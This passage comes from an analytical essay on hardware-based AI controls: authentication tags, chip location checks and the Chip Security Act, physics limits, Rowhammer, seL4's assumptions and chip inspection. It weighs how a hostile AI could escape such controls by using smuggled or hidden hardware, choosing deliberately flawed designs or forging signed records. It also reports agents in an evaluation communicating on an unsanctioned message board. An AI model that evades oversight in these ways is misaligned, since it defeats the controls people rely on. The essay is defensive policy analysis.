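Suppose an attacker has seen one approved sequence m with its tag t and wants a tag for a different sequence m′. For every possible value of a, exactly one value of b fits m and t, so all values of a remain equally likely. The right tag for m′ is t + a(m′ − m), again mod p, and each value of a gives a different answer. Even an attacker with a superintelligence or a quantum computer can only guess, with a 1/p chance of being right. A sequence of 60 bases fits into 120 bits, so p can be the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, which makes the chance about 6 × 10⁻³⁹.

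The method requires a fresh pair of numbers for each approval, and someone has to deliver them secretly. It removes a computational assumption but relies more heavily on the hardware. The machine can check an ordinary signature with only the board's public key, which is no use for forging approvals, but to check these tags it must store the same secrets that the board uses to make them. An attacker who reads those secrets without triggering zeroization can approve anything on that machine.

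Quantum key distribution could help deliver the secrets. Two parties send single particles of light through a fibre, and anyone who measures the particles on the way will generally disturb them, causing errors that the two parties can detect. The security comes from quantum mechanics, so of all cryptographic methods this is the closest to a guarantee from physical law.

Even so, the usual proofs assume that the light sources and detectors behave as the model describes. In 2010 physicists showed that they could control the detectors in two commercial systems by shining bright light into them, which would have let an eavesdropper learn the key unnoticed. In a newer approach, called device-independent, the two parties test their equipment through the statistics of its results, so they don't need a detailed model of how it works inside. They must still assume that no secrets leak from their laboratories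 and that the equipment's settings are random. In both approaches, the parties also need a way to confirm each other's identity, usually a short secret they shared beforehand.

### The state of chip mechanisms in 2026

Location checks have attracted the most political support of the proposed controls on AI chips, mainly because of smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal that moved $300 million worth of chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

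IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that manufacturers could add delay measurement through software alone, at relatively low cost. The method is less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated it on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that governments could put in place within about a year.

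Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who studied five types of location check with two colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They judged that only physical inspections and delay measurements were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurements in any of them. This strongly favors delay measurements, the cheaper method, but the result depends on their model of smuggling, and Feldgoise says delay measurements still have serious limitations. He expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but he says no enforcement could prevent smuggling completely, so he is not promising a worst-case guarantee.

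U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require security mechanisms on high-performance AI chips before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A version before the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) that August required a mechanism "that permits location verification" within a year of enactment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. In June, an amendment from Representative Huizenga (2026) called for an assessment of possible mechanisms and incentives to adopt them. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that by July the bill was set to be included in the Senate's annual defense bill. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating, with a final text expected in December.

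The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

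The bill requires much less than Tegmark and Omohundro propose. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which requires a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". The Commerce Department could choose to meet this requirement with periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move things beforehand. Even the delay check only detects that a chip has moved. A chip that responded from Shenzhen could keep computing, whereas the one Tegmark and Omohundro imagine would stop.

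Critics also doubt that location is the right thing to check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A token system could handle this better, because the regulator would issue tokens to a project instead of a place. But the regulator would have to know who was really behind the project.

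### AI on other hardware

These controls apply only to devices that contain them. A commenter on Dickson's post suggested that a hostile AI could set up its own factories in a hidden place, perhaps underground or off the planet, and build whatever it needed. Omohundro agreed that hidden AI could be a huge problem. His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that the most dangerous.

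He suggests networks of sensors to find hidden AI, each proven to transmit only when it detects a specified situation. Countries might then allow the sensors on their territory without fearing that they would reveal other secrets. He adds that he doesn't yet understand the dynamics very well. The plan also requires provable hardware almost everywhere, and nobody has built such hardware.

Existing computers are a more immediate difficulty. Omohundro says control would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centers, which governments can regulate, but he worries that models small enough for a mobile phone may be able to cause harm. Nobody can realistically add a token check to all the phones and processors that people already own. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li found for 8-bit operations, the chips in use when a rule took effect would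 provide less than 6% of it after three years. But the computation required for a given AI task also falls each year, so those old chips could probably do more than they can now.

Tegmark and Omohundro's better answer is to put checks at many stages. In their example of a terrorist attack with a virus, the AI chips, the chip factories, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof or approval. An AI on a smuggled chip might still design the virus, but the synthesizer would not make it without the board's signature, whichever computer sent the request.

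This works only if the attacker can't get an unprotected synthesizer, and the unprotected ones sold today will keep working after the law changes. But they need fresh chemicals, because matter is conserved and no machine can make DNA out of nothing. A regulator who controlled the sale of those chemicals could eventually stop the old machines, unless their owners had a large stock or could make the chemicals themselves.

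## Checking the premises: the laws and the actual device

Even with a flawless proof that it makes only signed sequences, a DNA synthesizer may make unsigned ones because someone added a wire or because a chip does something its designers left out of their model. The proof depends on premises about the laws of physics, the behavior of circuits and materials, and the particular machine. If any premise is false, the proof no longer guarantees what the machine will do. Physicists have tested the laws very thoroughly, and engineers know circuits and materials fairly well, but a machine's owner may know very little about what is inside it.

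### How far known physics reaches

When Dickson complained that physics has no complete set of rules, Omohundro replied that it does for ordinary conditions. He relied on *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), in which physicist Sean Carroll argues that known particles and forces underlie everything in everyday life. Carroll calls the known laws the Core Theory. It combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity, but only where gravity is weak, so it leaves out black holes, neutron stars and the early universe.

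Experiments have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ electron volts (eV) per particle, and Carroll puts the everyday range at no more than about 10⁹ eV. A chemical bond involves less than 10 eV, and splitting a uranium nucleus involves about 2 × 10⁸ eV. The limit applies to each particle, so a machine doesn't exceed it just by using a lot of energy. The drone battery's 360 kJ amounts to 2 × 10²⁴ eV, but the battery contains more atoms than that, so the average is less than 1 eV per atom.

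Carroll's argument rests on the idea of an effective field theory, which is accurate up to some energy whatever happens at higher ones. In such a theory, an undiscovered particle could affect a machine only by exerting a force on ordinary matter. If the particle is heavy, its force has a very short range, roughly

r ≈ ħc/E,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, c is the speed of light and E is the energy needed to create the particle. For E = 10¹¹ eV, r is 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ m, about 400 times smaller than a proton's radius. If the particle is light, accelerators should have produced it already, unless it hardly interacts with ordinary matter. In that case it would hardly affect a machine either. A feeble force can add up over a large body, as gravity does, but physicists have looked for such forces with very sensitive balances and found none.

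Other physicists share this confidence. In *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), Frank Wilczek writes that the tests of the Core Theory's equations go far beyond what chemistry, biology or engineering requires. Carroll says he is not offering a proof, and he lists loopholes. He relies in part on an argument by Steven Weinberg in *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*. Weinberg thinks it "very likely" that any quantum theory that respects relativity, and in which distant experiments don't affect each other, looks like a quantum field theory at low energies, but he doesn't claim to have shown this rigorously.

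Omohundro adds that physicists would notice a failure. When measurements of the proton's radius disagreed by about 4%, they published hundreds of articles about it and now seem to have resolved the discrepancy.

### Complete laws and derived behavior

A commenter on Dickson's post offered to bet at high odds that Carroll is wrong. The commenter argued that nobody knows what the Core Theory predicts about turbulence or most manufacturing, because the calculations are far too large, so nobody would notice if the predictions were false. Newton's theory of gravity also seemed correct, and its small errors could pass for noise until Einstein developed a better theory.

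The historical example is weaker than it sounds, because the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859, more than 50 years before Einstein's theory, that Mercury's orbit was shifting in a way Newton's theory didn't explain. But astronomers spent decades looking for an unseen planet to account for the shift, so people can notice an anomaly and still misread it.

A second commenter defended Carroll by citing tests on small systems. Two very different ways of measuring the strength of electromagnetism agree to one part in 100 million, and the charges of the electron and the proton cancel to one part in 10²¹. It would be hard for an unknown effect to change how water freezes without showing up in any of these tests.

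This commenter also said that physicists usually know what they are leaving out. Nobody includes the gravity between molecules when calculating the freezing point of water, and a short estimate shows why. The gravitational energy of two neighbouring water molecules is about

Gm²/r ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵² J,

where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of a molecule and r is the distance between them. The hydrogen bond that holds them together is about 10³² times stronger.

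The first commenter replied that such approximations are specific to each application and that most depend on measurements of the thing one wants to predict. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict ice VII, a form of ice that appears under high pressure. When engineers can't derive an effect, they often deal with it by building things much stronger than necessary.

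The two commenters were partly defending different claims. There is very good evidence for one, that the known laws are complete in the everyday range. The other, that engineers can derive a device's behavior from those laws, is mostly false. According to the second commenter, physicists in 2024 could calculate nuclei of about two particles directly from the theory of the strong force, while an oxygen nucleus has 16. Carroll makes no claim about these higher levels. Even the second commenter probably agreed with the first about formal verification, and insisted only that an impossibly powerful computer would get the freezing point right.

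A safety proof can therefore take the laws of physics as given, but it needs a lot of other information. For example, to prove that a steel hook will hold a load, someone has to pull samples of that steel until they break.

Omohundro also acknowledges two gaps in physics. Physicists can't yet fully derive definite measurements from quantum equations, or the statistics of a gas from the behavior of individual molecules. For a gas, they assume that molecules are uncorrelated before they collide. Omohundro would add such assumptions to a proof as axioms, but he calls this risky because an adversary with fine enough control over matter might violate them. In a small-scale precedent, the physicist Erwin Hahn showed in 1950 that a radio pulse can bring back a signal from atomic nuclei after it has seemingly faded into random noise. Nobody can do anything similar with the air in a room, and Omohundro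 doesn't expect anyone to.

### Pushing a machine out of the tested range

Omohundro proposes using known physics to bound what an AI would need to get beyond the range in which that physics has been tested. This isn't circular, because an AI that starts inside the range has to obey the known laws until it reaches the edge.

For strong gravity this gives an excellent bound. Making a black hole of radius r means packing a mass of

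M = rc²/2G

into that radius. A radius of one millimetre takes 6.7 × 10²³ kg, about the mass of Mars. With a mere billion tonnes, one would have to squeeze the whole mass into a space about the size of a proton. The nearest known black hole is about 1,560 light-years away.

The bound on energy per particle is much weaker. The Large Hadron Collider already produces collisions of 1.3 × 10¹³ eV, 130 times Carroll's limit, so an adversary could try to take over an existing machine. A new one need not be huge. A typical superconducting accelerator, at 30 million volts per metre, needs more than 3 km to bring an electron to 10¹¹ eV, but experimental plasma accelerators have reached about 50 billion volts per metre over short distances. If someone could sustain that, two metres would be enough. As with the efficiency of chips, the bound depends on the best technology that anyone in the adversary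 class has.

However, going outside the range would not necessarily help an AI defeat a device. Cosmic-ray particles above 10¹¹ eV strike every square metre of the upper atmosphere several times a second, and nobody has seen them make a lock fail through unknown physics. Omohundro points out that 10¹¹ eV only marks how far accelerators have definitively explored, and he doubts that any particles beyond it would matter for the devices he has in mind. He is probably right, and an AI trying to get into a data center has easier options than new physics. He still wants designs that people can update as physics advances, and ideally a way to detect attempts to push a device outside the conditions its models cover.

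### A proof about the wrong layer

Cosmic rays create particles in the atmosphere that sometimes disturb the charge in a memory chip and flip a bit. This effect is well understood, but people who prove things about programs usually leave it out, because they reason about a model in which bits don't flip by themselves.

Chip designers work with a stack of models. The lowest describes the electrical behavior of silicon. Above it is the layout of wires and transistors, and above that a digital model in which every wire carries a 0 or a 1. A circuit might treat anything below 0.3 volts as 0 and anything above 0.7 volts as 1. As long as noise never pushes a signal across the gap, a programmer can ignore the voltages. Omohundro says today's chips isolate the layers from one another fairly well if the layout follows the manufacturer's design rules.

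An attack called Rowhammer gets around this separation. Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells packed closely together in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip renews it, typically about every 64 milliseconds. Opening one row again and again makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster, and a cell there may lose its value before the chip renews it. Now consider this short proof:

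1. A program can change a memory cell only by writing to it.
2. This program never writes to the cell that holds its access rights.
3. Therefore, this program can't change its access rights.

Line 2 may follow correctly from the program's code, but line 1 comes from the digital model, and Rowhammer makes it false. A program that reads only memory it has permission to read can still flip a bit in nearby memory. Ordinary electrical effects cause the flip, one layer below the digital layer that the proof describes.

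Engineers can try to make line 1 true again. If opening a row takes 50 nanoseconds, a program can open it about 1.3 million times in 64 milliseconds. If 10,000 openings were enough to flip a cell, the chip would have to renew its charges 128 times as often, which would leave little time for anything else. A better design counts how often programs open each row and renews the neighbouring rows early. Line 1 then depends on measuring the smallest number of openings that can flip any cell in that chip.

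According to Omohundro, the problem has worsened as memory has become denser, and attackers have kept finding ways around the fixes. He proposes a formal model of the electrical effect and a complete description of the dangerous access patterns. AI would then rewrite programs so that they provably avoid those patterns. This would protect existing memory chips only if the computer refused to run any program without such a proof, since an attacker has no reason to rewrite a malicious one.

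It is hard to decide how many layers a proof should include. Omohundro cited the container ship that lost power in March 2024 and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. A commenter replied that proving from basic physics that a ship will keep its power is impossible, while proving it from a circuit diagram is trivial, because power sources on circuit diagrams never fail. No level in between is obviously the right one. Omohundro answered that engineers can't prevent all physical failures but can bound their probability and limit the damage, for example with an anchor that drops when the ship's systems fail. This approach is sensible, but a bound on the probability of accidents doesn't cover sabotage of both the generator and the anchor.

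### What a verified kernel takes for granted

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and devices. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the seL4 kernel as an example of what people have verified with enormous effort. Its developers have machine-checked proofs that it behaves exactly as specified, and they are unusually open about what these proofs assume. The project's early paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the developers no longer have to trust the compiler on supported processors, because an automatic tool can verify its output.

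The current list on the seL4 website has five entries:

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | The small parts that people wrote by hand in the processor's own language are correct |
| Boot code | The kernel starts up in the state that the proof begins from |
| Machine interface | The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly |
| Hardware | The processor and memory do what their specifications require |
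| Direct memory access | Devices such as network cards, which can write to memory without going through the processor, don't overwrite protected data |

The developers check the low-level software by hand. They say they could in theory prove it correct too, and they have already done so for an earlier version of the boot code. The hardware assumption is harder to remove, and Rowhammer violates it. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, points out that faults can still occur in the parts the proof assumes are correct.

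Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a set of slides for the kernel's users, that "verified" doesn't mean "no bugs". A system built on a verified kernel doesn't automatically keep its parts separate, because that depends on how someone configures it. If the configuration lets an untrusted program share memory with the part that holds the secrets, the kernel will correctly enforce that arrangement. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a proof that assumed their isolation would have guaranteed nothing.

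### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson's fifth objection is that a valid proof doesn't show that a particular machine matches it. Suppose a laboratory buys a DNA synthesizer with a proof that a computer has checked line by line. The laboratory still doesn't know whether the machine's wires and transistors match the ones in the proof, or whether someone has added a back door. To find out, an inspector might have to take the machine apart down to its smallest components and compare them with the full plans, and sharing those plans creates a new security risk. With an AI service on the internet, the user never sees the hardware. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require intensive and continuous physical inspections, which he doesn't expect AI companies to accept.

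Better AI provers don't solve this problem, because a theorem may be true and still describe a different machine from the one that was built. The problem arises even with a device as simple as a lock. After a provably secure lock appeared on a list of proposed projects, one commenter offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that it would fail in its design, in its manufacture or by being "pickable". Omohundro declined the bet and said he was arguing that such projects should happen, not that they would.

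One reply to Dickson is to have the device monitor itself. Tegmark and Omohundro would have the sensors that trigger zeroization also warn other devices on the network. They would compare several sensors, since an attacker might fool a single camera. If three sensors each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, all three miss one attack in a million. But if the same trick fools all three, they still miss 1% of attacks, and an adversary will look for such a trick. Sensors also can't detect tampering that happened before they were switched on.

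Commercial chips are still far from this standard. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail on the protected areas of server processors from Intel and AMD. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. On Intel machines, they recovered keys that a processor uses to certify to a distant user which software it is running. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer pass for a protected one, so the user of an online service again faces the problem Dickson described. Both companies had said their designs don't protect against physical attacks of this kind, but a customer who hadn't read that exclusion might have expected them to.

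Another reply, from Omohundro, is to keep trustworthy records of how and where each part was made, how it travelled and who has maintained it. With these records, the port could have looked up the history of the ship's generators. A commenter doubted that this kind of failure begins with the design. The commenter argued that managers also have to approve a safe design without cutting features, shipyards have to build it as drawn, and crews have to follow the manuals, and that all this has to go right for some 60,000 ships. Omohundro expects robots to take over much of the physical work, with formal rules for every stage from raw materials to maintenance.

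Signed records make it harder to swap a part unnoticed, but a signature only shows who vouched for the part. A bribed inspector can sign a false record with a genuine key, and so can a hostile AI that controls a factory's computers.

### How well inspection works

Tegmark and Omohundro mention an especially subtle attack on a chip. Someone adds a hidden capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a certain rare instruction runs and opens a back door once it is full. Ordinary tests are unlikely to run that instruction often enough to reveal the attack. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for "design for transparency", meaning hardware in which an inspector's instruments are guaranteed to reveal changes above a certain size.

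In 2023 researchers in Germany and Belgium tested how well inspectors can check that an existing chip matches its design. They compared electron-microscope images of four chips with design files in which colleagues had made 40 small changes. They found 37 of the changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million circuit cells. They found every change on the older types of chip, made in 40- to 90-nanometre processes, and the three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, made in a 28-nanometre process.

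This is a very good result for catching careless tampering. It is not good enough for a worst-case guarantee, because an adversary would choose a change that inspectors miss, and because today's AI chips have features much smaller than 28 nanometres.

Preparing a chip for this kind of microscopy also destroys it, so an inspector can examine only a sample, and no chip in a working machine has been examined this way. Suppose someone has altered 10 chips in a batch of 1,000, and the inspector picks 100 at random. Even if the microscope reveals every change, the inspector has about a 35% chance of missing all 10 altered chips. If only one chip is altered, the chance of missing it is 90%.

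These results suggest a practical compromise. A proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code, so it doesn't need a fast modern chip. Engineers could build the checker in a 90-nanometre process, where inspectors can see the features clearly, and run the untrusted AI on the most advanced chips available. A saboteur might still escape detection if inspectors don't sample the altered chips, but would have fewer places to hide a change.

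### When an adversary does the designing

Design rules rely on the rarely stated premise that the designer wants the thing to work. The critic's point that a saboteur could follow every rule for bridges and still build in a fault applies to rulebooks in general, because they grow out of experience with honest designs. Suppose one in a million designs that follow the rules has a fatal flaw. If honest engineers build 10,000 bridges, the chance that at least one has the flaw is about 1%, so the rules look excellent. An AI that is trying to build a flawed bridge and can examine 100 million such designs will find about 100 with the flaw.

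Engineers sometimes find such gaps by accident. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a wind of about 65 km/h, four months after it opened. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of the wind, but not for the roadway twisting in a way that drew more energy from the wind.

Omohundro wants proofs that cover everything an adversary in the specified class can do. One method, branch and bound, divides the possible actions into regions and calculates a limit on the worst outcome in each. It discards a region if that limit is safe, and otherwise splits it into smaller regions and repeats the calculation. For a bridge, this could cover every permitted design and every wind speed up to some maximum. But the calculation includes only the forces in the model. Applied in 1940 to a model with only the steady push of the wind, it could have wrongly shown that the Tacoma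 Narrows Bridge was safe.

A customer can also restrict the AI to, say, 50 designs that people have built and used for decades, so that it can't search 100 million for a flaw. It could still pick the one least suited to the site, but an engineer can check 50 designs by hand. However, the customer gives up most of the benefit of a brilliant designer.

### Premises to ask for

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said he would rather people spent their time directly on threat modelling, that is, on working out what could go wrong. Writing down the premises of a proof involves much of the same work. Anyone who offers a guarantee based on physics should state the following, with the evidence for each:

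- **Laws:** which ones the proof uses, and why the device will stay within the range where physicists have tested them.
- **Boundary:** everything that can bring in energy or matter from outside.
- **Layers:** the lowest layer that the proof describes, and the measurements showing that nothing below it can upset the result.
- **World model:** how large its errors can be, including in situations that an adversary has chosen.
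- **Computation:** which mathematical problems nobody must be able to solve quickly.
- **Adversary class:** how much money, time and physical access attackers may have, and whether they may have designed or made any of the parts.
- **This device:** how the buyer can tell that it matches the proof, who inspected it or others from the same batch, and what has happened to it since.
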